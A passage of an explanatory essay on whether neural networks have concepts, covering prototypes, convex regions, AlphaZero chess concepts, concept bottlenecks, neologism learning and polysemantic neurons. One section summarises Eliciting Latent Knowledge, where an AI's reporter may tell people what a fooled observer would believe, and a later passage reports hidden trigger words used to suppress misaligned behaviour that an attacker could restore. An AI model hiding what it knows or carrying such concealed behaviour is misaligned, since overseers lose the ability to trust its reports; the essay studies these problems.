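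The models did much worse on typicality. For each item, Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between its vector and the vector for the category's name, then compared the ranking with people's ratings. With input-layer vectors, the correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models that generate text. The correlations were generally even weaker at the layers best for clustering.

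This is weaker evidence against prototypes than it might seem, because a prototype is the centre of a category, and the vector for the word "bird" needn't lie at the centre of the vectors for particular birds. People use "bird" and "robin" in different sentences, which alone could separate their vectors. Measuring how far each bird's vector is from the average of those vectors would be a more direct test.

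Shani and colleagues also asked how efficiently the categories compress the items. Their score, where lower is better, adds two quantities:

score = complexity + β × spread

Complexity is the number of bits that an item's category reveals about which item it is. With eight items, complexity is 0 bits if all the items are in one category, 1 bit if they are split into two equal categories, and 3 bits if each has its own. Spread is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its category. With β set to 1, the models' clusters always scored lower than the human categories. The researchers conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep detail that seems inefficient but helps them reason flexibly.

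The comparison favours the models, though, because k-means clustering looks for groups with a small spread, and the researchers calculated the spread from the models' own vectors. The human categories were not fitted to those vectors. The result shows that human categories aren't the most compact way to divide up a language model's activation space, but it is weak evidence of how compactly people represent them.

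### Averages against exemplars

Shani and colleagues explicitly avoid choosing between prototypes and exemplars. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) applies both to the same activation vectors. Xu, Zhang and colleagues gave the language model LLaMA3-70B a list of descriptions, each followed by an arrow and the right word, and then a new description and an arrow. For example, "Earth's natural satellite" should lead to "moon". They recorded the activation vector at the final arrow, just before the model named the object.

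For the comparison, they used 962 everyday objects in 23 categories that people had labelled. They took out one object at a time and tried to recover its category from the others. The prototype rule chose the category with the closest average. The exemplar rule chose the category *K* with the highest support:

support(*K*) = average of exp(−β × distance) over the members of *K*

Here β is the sensitivity, and distance is 1 minus the similarity of two vectors. With 48 worked examples in the prompt, the prototype rule was right for 90.9% of the objects and the exemplar rule for 87.5%. On an older version of the categories, the figures were 92.4% and 88.6%. Static word vectors were less accurate under both rules.

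Xu and colleagues set β to 100, the value that gave the exemplar rule its best accuracy, but the rule still did worse than the averages. At this β, an object just 0.05 farther away than another gets about 1/148 of the weight, so the rule depends mostly on an object's nearest neighbours. The averages probably did better because the categories form fairly compact clusters, in which a single neighbour from another category can make the exemplar rule misclassify an object.

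But this doesn't show that LLaMA3-70B uses prototypes. The researchers applied both rules from outside, as with a probe, and didn't test whether the model compares objects with an average. They also left out objects that belonged to more than one category, and the rules are more likely to disagree on such borderline cases. A better test would use items like the one at 6 in the earlier example and check which category the model itself chooses.

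### Testing for convex regions

Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, tested Gärdenfors's claim on networks for images, speech, text, human movement and blood cells. They used two measures:

- *Euclidean convexity*: take two inputs that the network puts in the same class, and mark ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between their activation vectors. Pass each point through the rest of the network and count how many end up in that class.
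- *Graph convexity*: link each activation vector to its ten nearest neighbours, find the shortest path between two members of a class, and count how many of the stops along the way belong to the class.

Graph convexity allows for curved arrangements, where the straight line between two members may run through an empty part of the space.

Euclidean convexity is always 100% at the last layer because the final class scores are linear. If "cat" scores 2 higher than "dog" at one point and 4 higher at another, it scores 3 higher halfway between them. This convexity follows from the network's design, so only the earlier layers provide evidence. In the network for human movement, Euclidean convexity was already about 80% at the first measured layer before any training on the specific classes.

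Graph convexity was well above the level for random labels in all five domains. Training the networks further on the specific classes generally raised both graph and Euclidean convexity. The networks also tended to recognise a class better after this training if it was more convex beforehand, with a correlation of 0.24 for Euclidean and 0.22 for graph convexity. Lars Kai Hansen, who led the study, calls this "a powerful insight" in the university news article *Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen, 2025). It fits Gärdenfors's view that convex concepts are easier to learn. But a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation, so convexity predicts little about how well a network will learn any particular class.

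The regions also reflect the network's categories, not people's. Tětková and colleagues counted an input as a cat if the network classified it as one, so a dog that the network mistook for a cat was part of the "cat" region. A network could therefore have perfectly convex categories that no person would recognise. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) found in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* that convexity correlates with how closely image networks match human behaviour.

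Whether a concept is convex also depends on the space. In the earlier layer with the four animals, the point halfway between the tiger and the zebra is also halfway between the lion and the cow. "Striped" and "not striped" therefore can't both be convex there. In a space with one dimension for how striped an animal is, both would be convex.

### Finding sweetness

Gärdenfors's dimensions are qualities that people perceive, so a closer test of his theory would be to recover those qualities from a network. Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2025), in *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings*, did this for tastes, among other things. They gave a language model the phrase "a very sweet food" and used the resulting vector as the direction for sweetness. They scored each food's sweetness by taking the dot product of its vector with that direction. Using a description avoids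 having to pick example foods. If banana were the only example of a sweet food, the direction might represent yellow instead.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on 590 foods that people had rated for six tastes. The task was to pick which of two foods had more of a given taste. With the unmodified Llama3-8B, the method was right 53.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The vectors for descriptions and for foods lay in different parts of the activation space, so comparing them was not very informative. Kumar and colleagues then trained the model to bring descriptions closer to their examples, such as "long river" to the Nile and the Amazon. GPT-4o had written this training material, which covered only 123 properties. Accuracy rose to 72.4%, and further training on ratings of rocks, smells and music raised it to 72.6%.

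So little training is unlikely to have taught the model how hundreds of foods taste. More likely, the model already had much of this information, and the training made it readable in this way. After the training, the sweetness values correlated with people's ratings at 0.75, although the value for coffee with sugar was much too high.

Despite the paper's title, "a very sweet food" is not a prototype in Rosch's sense, because it describes an extreme rather than a typical case. The experiment also recovers only dimensions, not the regions within them. It supports the idea that language models can place foods along human qualities, but does not test whether "dessert" or "fruit" would be a convex region in the resulting space.

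### Does a dog detector have the concept dog?

Suppose one unit in a network responds strongly to dogs and to hardly anything else. Philosophers disagree about whether this is enough for the network to have the concept "dog".

Atomism offers the best case that a single unit can represent a concept. If "dog" gets its meaning from a reliable connection with dogs, then a unit with that connection has the same meaning, whatever else the network can do. *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication* describes a network built around a similar idea, in which a concept is a short vector that sets up the network to answer one question, such as whether a picture shows an apple.

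Supporters of this view can also point out that people with very different beliefs share concepts. Someone who thinks whales are fish could hardly be wrong about whales without having the concept "whale". Anyone who says that having a concept requires making certain inferences has to specify which ones. Quine argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that no clear line separates what belongs to a word's meaning from what people merely believe about the thing, and Fodor used this argument against theories that define concepts by inferences.

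But detection alone doesn't determine what counts as a mistake. If the unit also responds to foxes at dusk, it could be a dog detector that sometimes fails or a flawless detector of anything that is either a dog or a fox at dusk. On Fodor's account, the response to foxes is a mistake if it depends on the response to dogs, but not the other way round. This is hard to test in a network, because switching off the unit removes both responses.

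The case against treating detectors as concepts starts from how people use concepts to make inferences. The philosopher Robert Brandom, in *Articulating Reasons* (2000), considers a parrot trained to say "that's red" when it sees something red. The parrot sorts things correctly, but it doesn't know that red things are coloured or that they aren't green, so Brandom denies that it has the concept. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science similarly notes that someone who recognises an apple can infer how it will probably taste and that it will bruise if dropped.

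In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans added a requirement he called the generality constraint. Anyone who can think that Rex is hungry and that Tom is asleep must also be able to think that Rex is asleep and that Tom is hungry. An image classifier that can only output "dog" fails this test, because it can't represent that the dog is asleep or that there is no dog. The constraint may be too strict, since animals and infants that recognise many things but can't recombine them freely could also count as having no concepts.

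The two sides disagree less on this point than they seem to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that supporters of mental symbols generally hold that the symbols combine into structured thoughts, whose content depends on the parts and their arrangement. Fodor didn't think that having the concept "dog" required any particular belief about dogs, but he did think concepts were parts of thoughts, so an isolated dog detector would hardly count as a concept even on his view.

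Language models do better than image classifiers on both requirements. Xu and colleagues gave LLaMA3-70B a misleading example that paired an object's description with a meaningless symbol, then asked it for the object's name. With no other examples, the model repeated the symbol. As the researchers added correct examples for other objects, it increasingly gave the right word. They take such results as support for conceptual role semantics, the view that a concept's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts and its role in thinking. The misleading example affected the smaller LLaMA3-8B more.

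The evidence for recombination is weaker. When Xu and colleagues scrambled all the words in a description, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 77.5%, so the model used the word order but could often name the object without it. They also note that a model doesn't necessarily use these representations when it generates ordinary text. McCoy and colleagues provide more direct evidence, since editing a word's role in the activations could make a model treat the lawyer as the clever one. But Evans's constraint covers every combination of a thinker's concepts, and experiments can test only a sample.

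Some philosophers would say that neither inference nor recombination can settle whether a network has a concept, because both concern what happens inside the thinker. In *Concepts*, Rey (1998) describes externalist theories, on which people have the concept "water" partly because they interact with H₂O and defer to experts about what counts as water. A language model trained only on text has never interacted with water, though it has learned from people who have. Two-factor theories divide a concept into an internal part, which helps to explain behaviour, and an external part, which determines what the concept applies to. On such a theory, a model might have the internal part of "water", but philosophers could still dispute whether it has the external part.

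How much this matters depends on the explanation. "The score rose because the network detected a dog" requires only a detector that affects the score. "The model mentioned barking because it took the animal for a dog" also requires an inference from dogs to barking. A researcher could test for this by switching on the unit for dogs in a language model and checking whether its answers about barking, leads and vets change. They could also test recombination by giving the model sentences in which the dog chases the cat and others in which the cat chases the dog, and checking whether it keeps track of which animal is the dog.

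## Do human and network categories match?

A network might recognise dogs, infer that they bark and still count wolves as dogs. An ontology is the set of categories that a person or a system uses to divide up the world, and ontology mismatch is the case where a network's categories and a person's don't line up. It takes four forms:

| Form | Example | Effect on an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| missing concept | the network recognises zebras by black-and-white edges and has nothing for stripes | "because it is striped" names something the network doesn't have |
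| extra concept | the network relies on a mixture of texture and lighting that nobody has named | the explanation leaves out part of the cause |
| different boundary | the network's category for dogs includes wolves | "because it is a dog" is right for most photographs and wrong for some |
| different basis | the network picks out exactly the zebras in its test photographs, but by the grassland behind them | the explanation works until someone photographs a zebra in a stable |

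Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, distinguish missing concepts, which humans have and machines lack, from extra concepts, which only machines have. They expect even the concepts that humans and machines seem to share to differ on careful inspection. One of their examples is a neuron that other researchers called the "sentiment neuron" because it tracked the sentiment of texts reasonably well. They would rather give it a new label, as a reminder that this machine concept only partly matches the human one.

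A mismatch is hardest to notice when the network and people base the same category on different features. The test that Barbiero and colleagues propose for a sound translation compares only which objects satisfy which terms, so it can detect that a network's "dog" includes wolves but not that its "zebra" depends on the grassland.

### Reasons to expect agreement

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis (*Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, 2021) starts from the idea that most details of a physical system make no difference to anything far away from it. To predict how a tank of gas will affect its surroundings, you need a few quantities such as pressure and temperature, and the position of each molecule adds almost nothing. The hypothesis is that most systems have short summaries like these, that these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, and that a wide variety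 of learning systems will arrive at roughly the same ones. The first claim could be true without the second, since the world might have useful summaries that people have never noticed.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues make a related claim about networks in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They think that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. They argue mainly that few representations work well for many tasks at once, and that larger networks are more likely to find them. To compare two networks, they find each input's nearest neighbours in both activation spaces and count how many the two lists share. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a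 real difference.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that common similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks' representations don't really match. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but networks still matched in which inputs they placed close together. Networks that match in this way can still draw category boundaries differently. For example, two networks may both place wolves next to dogs while only one classifies wolves as dogs.

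Networks can also agree with each other without agreeing with people. Shani and colleagues found that language models roughly reproduce human categories but rank the members of a category quite differently than people do. Where networks do match people, they may have learned the categories from human text and photographs instead of finding them in the world.

### Reasons to expect divergence

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, ask how people could get an AI system to report what it knows. In their main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the video still shows a diamond. The AI may know that the diamond is gone, because it needed to model the tampering to predict the video.

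To extract this knowledge, researchers could train a reporter, a component that reads the AI's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" But they can supply correct answers only for cases that people understand, and two different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One translates the AI's knowledge into human terms. The other predicts what a person watching the video would believe, so it will answer "yes" when the tampering is good enough to fool people.

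Ontology identification is the problem of finding what in the AI's model of the world corresponds to "diamond". If the AI has a variable for the diamond, the translating reporter is simple and training might well find it. If the AI instead predicts the video from atoms, or from quantities that people have no terms for, the reporter has to compute from these whether there is a diamond, which may be more complicated than imitating a person. A training method that favours simple reporters could therefore select the imitator. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so it is enough for them that such a mismatch is possible, and they don't show that it is likely.

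Hewitt and colleagues go further and assume that people and machines conceptualise the world differently. They reject the view that larger models will close the gap automatically. Models react strongly to small changes in a prompt that people find meaningless, and Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap to widen as machines become better than people at more tasks. This prediction isn't obvious, because greater skill doesn't always require different concepts. For example, a pocket calculator does long division better than people do, using the same numbers.

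### Human concepts in AlphaZero

Chess is a good test of these expectations. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. It never saw a human game, so it can't have copied any concepts it shares with people.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in AlphaZero's network. They define a concept as a function from a chess position to a number, such as 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took some concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that judges positions by hand-written rules, and wrote 116 others themselves. For each concept, they trained linear probes on 50,000 to 100,000 positions from human games, with a separate probe for every layer and for many points during AlphaZero's training.

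The probes generally did poorly on the raw input and on the untrained network, so their later success reflects something AlphaZero learned. For many concepts, accuracy rose quickly after about 32,000 of the million training steps. McGrath and colleagues also predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of positions from piece counts alone. The best-fitting weights approached the conventional values of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. This supports the natural abstraction hypothesis, but chess is a favourable setting because its rules are the same for everyone and largely determine what a queen is worth.

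The match was not complete, and for some concepts it got worse. Stockfish's measure of threats became easier and then harder to read from AlphaZero's activations as AlphaZero grew stronger. In all 12 of the cases where the probe for Stockfish's overall score most overrated White's position, White could take Black's queen in an exchange of pieces. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's network has to look ahead a little because its search may stop halfway through an exchange. Stockfish has separate code that follows exchanges further, so its scoring rules don't need to consider them. The two programs apparently differ on what counts as "a good position for White" because they use their scores for different purposes.

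Most concepts became no easier to detect in the activations after about the tenth of the network's 20 blocks of layers. The later blocks may be choosing a move, or they may be computing something that wasn't on the list of concepts tested. When McGrath and colleagues factorised the activations without labels, they couldn't explain most of the factors in the later layers.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) found a similar pattern in a different kind of network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers accuracy fell to 50–65%. The paper describes this as a drift toward "alien representations". Accuracy would also fall if the deeper layers had already used the concept to choose a move and no longer kept it in a form that the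 probes can detect.

AlphaZero networks trained on the same game can learn to play it differently. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points and examined a common opening in which experts consider two replies equally good. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the alternative 86–89%. These are preferences between moves, so the four networks could still have the same concepts.

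### Concepts missing from human games

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero without labels for concepts humans don't already have, and tried to teach what they found to grandmasters. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that must be useful for some task and contain nothing irrelevant.

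AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones and looked for a vector *v* that could explain the preference:

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*

Here *z*ₜ⁺ is the activation vector for the position at step *t* of the preferred continuation, and *z*ₜ⁻ is the vector for the same step of a worse continuation. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s entries, so minimising it sets most of them to zero. The preferred continuation must score higher than the worse one by some margin, since otherwise *v* = 0 would be the smallest solution. To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where a stronger and a slightly weaker version of AlphaZero rated different moves as best.

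They then kept only the vectors whose concepts could be taught to a student network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplified a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Students improved much faster with these positions than with random ones from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

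The novelty filter tested whether *v* could be reconstructed more accurately from directions found in AlphaZero's games than from directions found in human games. It removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so roughly 18 of every 1,000 survived both filters. "Novel" has a narrow meaning here because the test compares games as AlphaZero's network represents them. A grandmaster may already know an idea that passes the test but rarely appears in recorded games.

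Four grandmasters took part, all world championship title winners. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
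| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In total, the grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. Performance rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because if each concept counts as one observation, eight gains, three ties and two losses with this average can't have a standard error below about 0.32. The gain may still be real, but if gains and losses were equally likely, at least eight of the ten concepts that changed would show gains about 5% of the time.

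The study's larger problem is that it had no comparison group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may have just learned to look for more counterintuitive moves, although they think such experienced players are less susceptible to this. There is some reason for concern, because student networks trained on a concept's examples also played better in random positions. A second group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero moves would have helped separate general improvement from learning a concept. So the small sample can show that top players can get better at predicting AlphaZero's moves from a few examples, but not what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, or that the grandmasters learned the particular concepts that the vectors represent.

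It is also unclear whether these are extra concepts or familiar ones with different boundaries. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the same square. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. Strong players know every part of this plan. Schut and colleagues suggest that people have fixed ideas about which concepts matter in which positions, while AlphaZero combines them more freely. They also admit it isn't clear what the puzzles for this concept have in common.

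The forum post *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero* connects this work to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge and mentions Collin Burns's argument that methods without human labels should still work on systems that surpass people. The chess study gives stronger support for finding concepts this way than for working out what they are.

### Imposing human concepts in training

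Another way to deal with mismatch is to impose human concepts during training, as concept bottleneck models do. But a unit trained to predict "black wings" can give the right answers while relying on something other than the color of the wings.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues looked for this problem by using heat maps to see which pixels affected each predicted attribute of a bird. A unit for wing colour should depend mainly on the wing, but the maps didn't highlight the relevant part of the bird. Heat maps are easy to misread, so this evidence would be weak by itself. The species-wide labels make it more believable, because they let a network predict wing colour from the beak.

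*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes a different fault, in which a unit can predict its own concept correctly but also carry other information. Suppose the unit for "striped" outputs 0.1 for horses and 0.3 for cows. Both values mean "probably not striped", so the unit scores well on its labels. But the next layer can use the difference to tell horses from cows, and the explanation will then attribute the decision to stripes.

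In one experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, a network had units for only two handwritten digits, 4 and 5, yet the outputs of these units helped to predict whether other digits were odd or even. Rounding every output to 0 or 1 would stop a unit labelled "striped" from distinguishing horses from cows. But the researchers found that such remedies don't fully solve the problem, because many rounded outputs together can still encode something that none of their labels describes.

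### New words for network concepts

Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words for machine concepts instead of forcing them into existing human words. Some of these neologisms would teach a human concept to a model, and others would teach a machine concept to people. A good one should be general enough to be useful in many situations and specific enough to be informative, as "doomscrolling" is. A word is also easier to combine with other words than a long description is, as "house" is in "houseboat".

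Their method adds one word to a frozen model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents this word at the input. Each training example has a prompt that contains the new word, a response that fits its intended meaning and another that doesn't. Training continues until the model is more likely to produce the response that fits. If a prompt doesn't contain the word, the model behaves exactly as before.

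They tried this on the language model Gemma in three small experiments:

- *Length.* Gemma never kept to the requested length when the prompt asked it to "ensure" that a response had 400–600 or 600–1,000 words. With a new word in place of "ensure", it did so much more often.
- *Variety.* When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number. A new word for "diverse" made the guesses much more varied.
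- *Quality.* Gemma rated its own responses, and the new word learned to stand for the ones it rated highly. Responses to a request for an "extremely" good answer, with the new word for "good", averaged 3.8 out of 5. With "extremely not", they averaged 3.2.

Only the word for quality expresses a machine concept. The difference between 3.8 and 3.2 shows that the word has some of the intended effect, but not that it captures Gemma's concept of quality better than the ordinary word "good" would.

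### Understanding or control

A new word gives people control if using it changes the model's responses as intended. It gives them understanding if they can also tell what the word applies to, including in cases they haven't seen.

The evidence for control is good. In a larger follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and short answers. On average, the words moved Gemma's responses 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to that of the training examples. Another word stood for responses to which a stronger model, Gemini, would assign a higher probability than to a given response. This word succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% for five examples in the prompt instead. Few people could say which of two responses Gemini would assign the higher probability,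 so here control clearly doesn't depend on human understanding.

New words give less impressive control where English already has a word. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compared new words with plain English instructions in Mistral 7B. Both closed about 95% of the gap for short answers, but for answers that suit children, the instruction closed 86% and the new word 69%.

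To find out what a new word meant, Hewitt and colleagues asked the model, Gemma. It described the word for wrong answers as "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt", although the training had included no descriptions. The researchers then tested longer descriptions by putting them into the prompt in place of the word. On average, the descriptions had 83% of the intended effect. For a word that made Gemma say "like" more often, the description had only 32% of the intended effect, although the word itself had the full effect.

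Even a description that passes this check may not help a person. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of a word that produced single-sentence answers, one of its suggestions was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" shortened Gemma's responses from an average of 43 sentences to 16, and it worked on a Gemini model too. They call this a machine-only synonym. The check measures whether a description works on a model, so "lack" can pass even though a person reading it would not know that it means "brief".

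Two papers from 2026 use new words in ways that further separate controlling a model from understanding it. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trains a new word on many written definitions of a human concept, with the new word replacing the concept's name. The model learns the concept from people, who learn nothing new from the process.

Training a language model on reckless advice about extreme sports can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. An existing remedy puts an instruction such as "You give dangerous extreme sports advice" before every bad example, so that the model links the behaviour to the instruction. But users can type that instruction and bring the behaviour back. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) replace the instruction with a new trained word, which users are not supposed to know, and delete the word before anyone uses the model.

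In one model, typing the English instruction then led to misaligned answers 0.1% of the time, compared with 32% under a version of the older method. The word works here because people and the model don't share it. The approach failed for sycophancy and harassment. It also hides the behaviour instead of removing it, and in one of the three models, an attacker with access to the model's internal numbers could bring much of it back.

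These experiments measure how a word affects a model, whereas the chess study measured what people learned without words. A comparable test of the word for Gemma's concept of quality would show people some responses that fit the word and some that don't, then ask them which of two new responses Gemma would rate higher. If they did no better than people who had only heard the word "good", they could use the new word to control Gemma's answers but would not have learned from it what Gemma rates highly.

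## Are neurons concepts?

Before anyone can name a network's concepts, they have to find the units to name. Neurons are the obvious candidates because they are already part of the network, so nobody has to train a probe or a dictionary to get them. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) contrasts two ways of studying language models. Some researchers look for single neurons that specialise in something, such as punctuation. Others treat a layer as a whole and look for directions, which may involve every neuron in it. Researchers began with neurons, had largely turned to directions by 2023, and returned to neurons in 2026.

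### Giving neurons labels

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues matched the units of image classifiers with human-defined concepts. They used pictures in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials. The units they studied respond to each part of a picture separately, so each one produces a coarse map. For every unit, the researchers set a threshold that only 0.5% of its responses exceeded and marked the areas above it. Across the whole collection, they compared these areas with the ones that people had labelled:

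overlap = (area both marked and labelled) / (area marked, labelled or both)

A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap was above 0.04. Suppose a unit marks 100 squares, dogs cover 300 squares, and 16 squares are in both groups. The overlap is 16 divided by the 384 squares in at least one group, or about 0.042, so the unit is a dog detector even though 84% of what it marks isn't dog. The threshold has to be low because a unit marks so little. If dogs cover 5% of the pictures and the unit marks 0.5%, all of it on dogs, the overlap is only 0.1.

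When a unit matched several concepts, Bau and colleagues named it after the one with the greatest overlap, so the name leaves out whatever else the unit responds to.

### Cat faces and car fronts

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known example is in InceptionV1, an early image classifier. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes it as responding to cat faces and to the fronts of cars.

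Superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, is one explanation for the observed polysemanticity of neurons. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents stripes, grass and snow along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A photograph that shows only grass has the activations (−0.5, 0.87). The dot product of these activations with the grass direction is about 1, and with each of the other two directions it is about −0.5, so a later layer that sets negative values to zero detects only grass. The first neuron is polysemantic because its activation changes with all three concepts. The arrangement works only if the concepts rarely occur together, because their directions cancel out in a photograph with all three, which gives (0, 0).

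A neuron can also be polysemantic even when the layer has enough neurons to give each concept its own. If the layer represents only stripes and grass, along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), the first neuron again responds to both. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that polysemantic units arise in models with spare capacity, and that nobody has measured how much polysemanticity each cause produces in a trained model.

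Some of the overlap may occur because neurons encode words rather than their meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) compares neurons that respond to one word in two senses, such as "bank", with neurons that respond to different words for the same thing. Most of the neurons shared by both senses of "bank" encode the word itself. The usual measures count them as evidence of superposition, even though a neuron for the word "bank" isn't combining two concepts. The shared neurons were also six percentage points worse at telling the senses apart than neurons that respond to one sense.

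Neurons looked even less promising in 2023, when researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 explain the neurons of the older model GPT-2. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example "this neuron activates for military related words". GPT-4 then tried to predict each neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and most of the explanations led to poor predictions. Nick Cammarata, who started the project, recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. In a small language model that Anthropic studied in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. A low score can mean that a neuron has no simple meaning, or that GPT-4 or the human rater failed to find one.

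### Few neurons for one behaviour

The neurons in these debates about language models are inside blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). For each word fragment, the model keeps a running activation vector. An MLP block computes thousands of neuron activations *h*ᵢ from this vector and adds the result back:

new vector = old vector + Σᵢ *h*ᵢ*w*ᵢ

Each *w*ᵢ is a fixed vector that belongs to one neuron. A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction has the same form, but uses vectors learned by the autoencoder instead of the network itself.

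*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons between neurons and sparse autoencoders should have used the neurons' activations, *h*ᵢ. They used the entries of the block's output, Σᵢ *h*ᵢ*w*ᵢ, each of which mixes contributions from all the neurons. The activations are a better choice because the model applies a nonlinear function to each of them separately, so rotating the axes at that point would change what the block computes, whereas no such step favours the axes of the output.

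To compare the options, they looked for circuits, which are small sets of units that account for one behaviour. The behaviour was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The secretaries near the cars", it should prefer "have" to "has". Let *m* be the difference between the model's scores for the right and the wrong verb. The test replaces every unit outside the circuit with its average activation and measures how much of the difference survives:

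faithfulness = (*m* with only the circuit − *m* with nothing) / (*m* with the full model − *m* with nothing)

"With nothing" means that every unit is set to its average activation. If the full model gives a difference of 4, the averages give 0, and the circuit gives 3.8, the faithfulness is 0.95. A second measure, completeness, is the same score when only the circuit's units are set to their averages, and it should be near 0.

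In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of neuron activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of output entries. With a better method of ranking neurons by influence, about 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. Circuits made of dictionary features were no smaller, even though they require training a dictionary first.

This is good evidence that a small share of the neurons drives the choice of verb, but not that each of them means something, because the test doesn't measure what any neuron responds to. And since the set contains 200 neurons, no single neuron in Llama is the concept "plural subject", if that is a concept. The neurons are closer to readable units in a second task, where the model has to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for particular steps,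 such as getting from the city to its state, and they could change the answer by changing those neurons.

### One main job

Cammarata, now at the company Goodfire, goes much further. The essay's working hypothesis is that networks were never tangled in the way superposition suggests. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both have. If so, the neuron was never polysemantic, and researchers had missed what its responses have in common.

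Some caution is needed here because it is easy to find a shared property after the fact, even for plums and lawnmowers. The V shape is a better hypothesis than most because it predicts responses to new pictures. The neuron should respond to a bare V on a blank background, and it should respond more weakly to a cat's face with the V painted out than to the intact face.

*Zoom In* also showed a car detector whose signal appeared to spread into several dog neurons in the next layer. The paper suggested that the network was storing the car there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

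The stronger argument comes from retraining. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, using newer techniques that help deep layers learn, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had made the original layer hard to interpret, the retrained layer should have been hard to interpret too, because the new network has no more neurons. Smaller versions had neurons for coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that each combined unrelated concepts.

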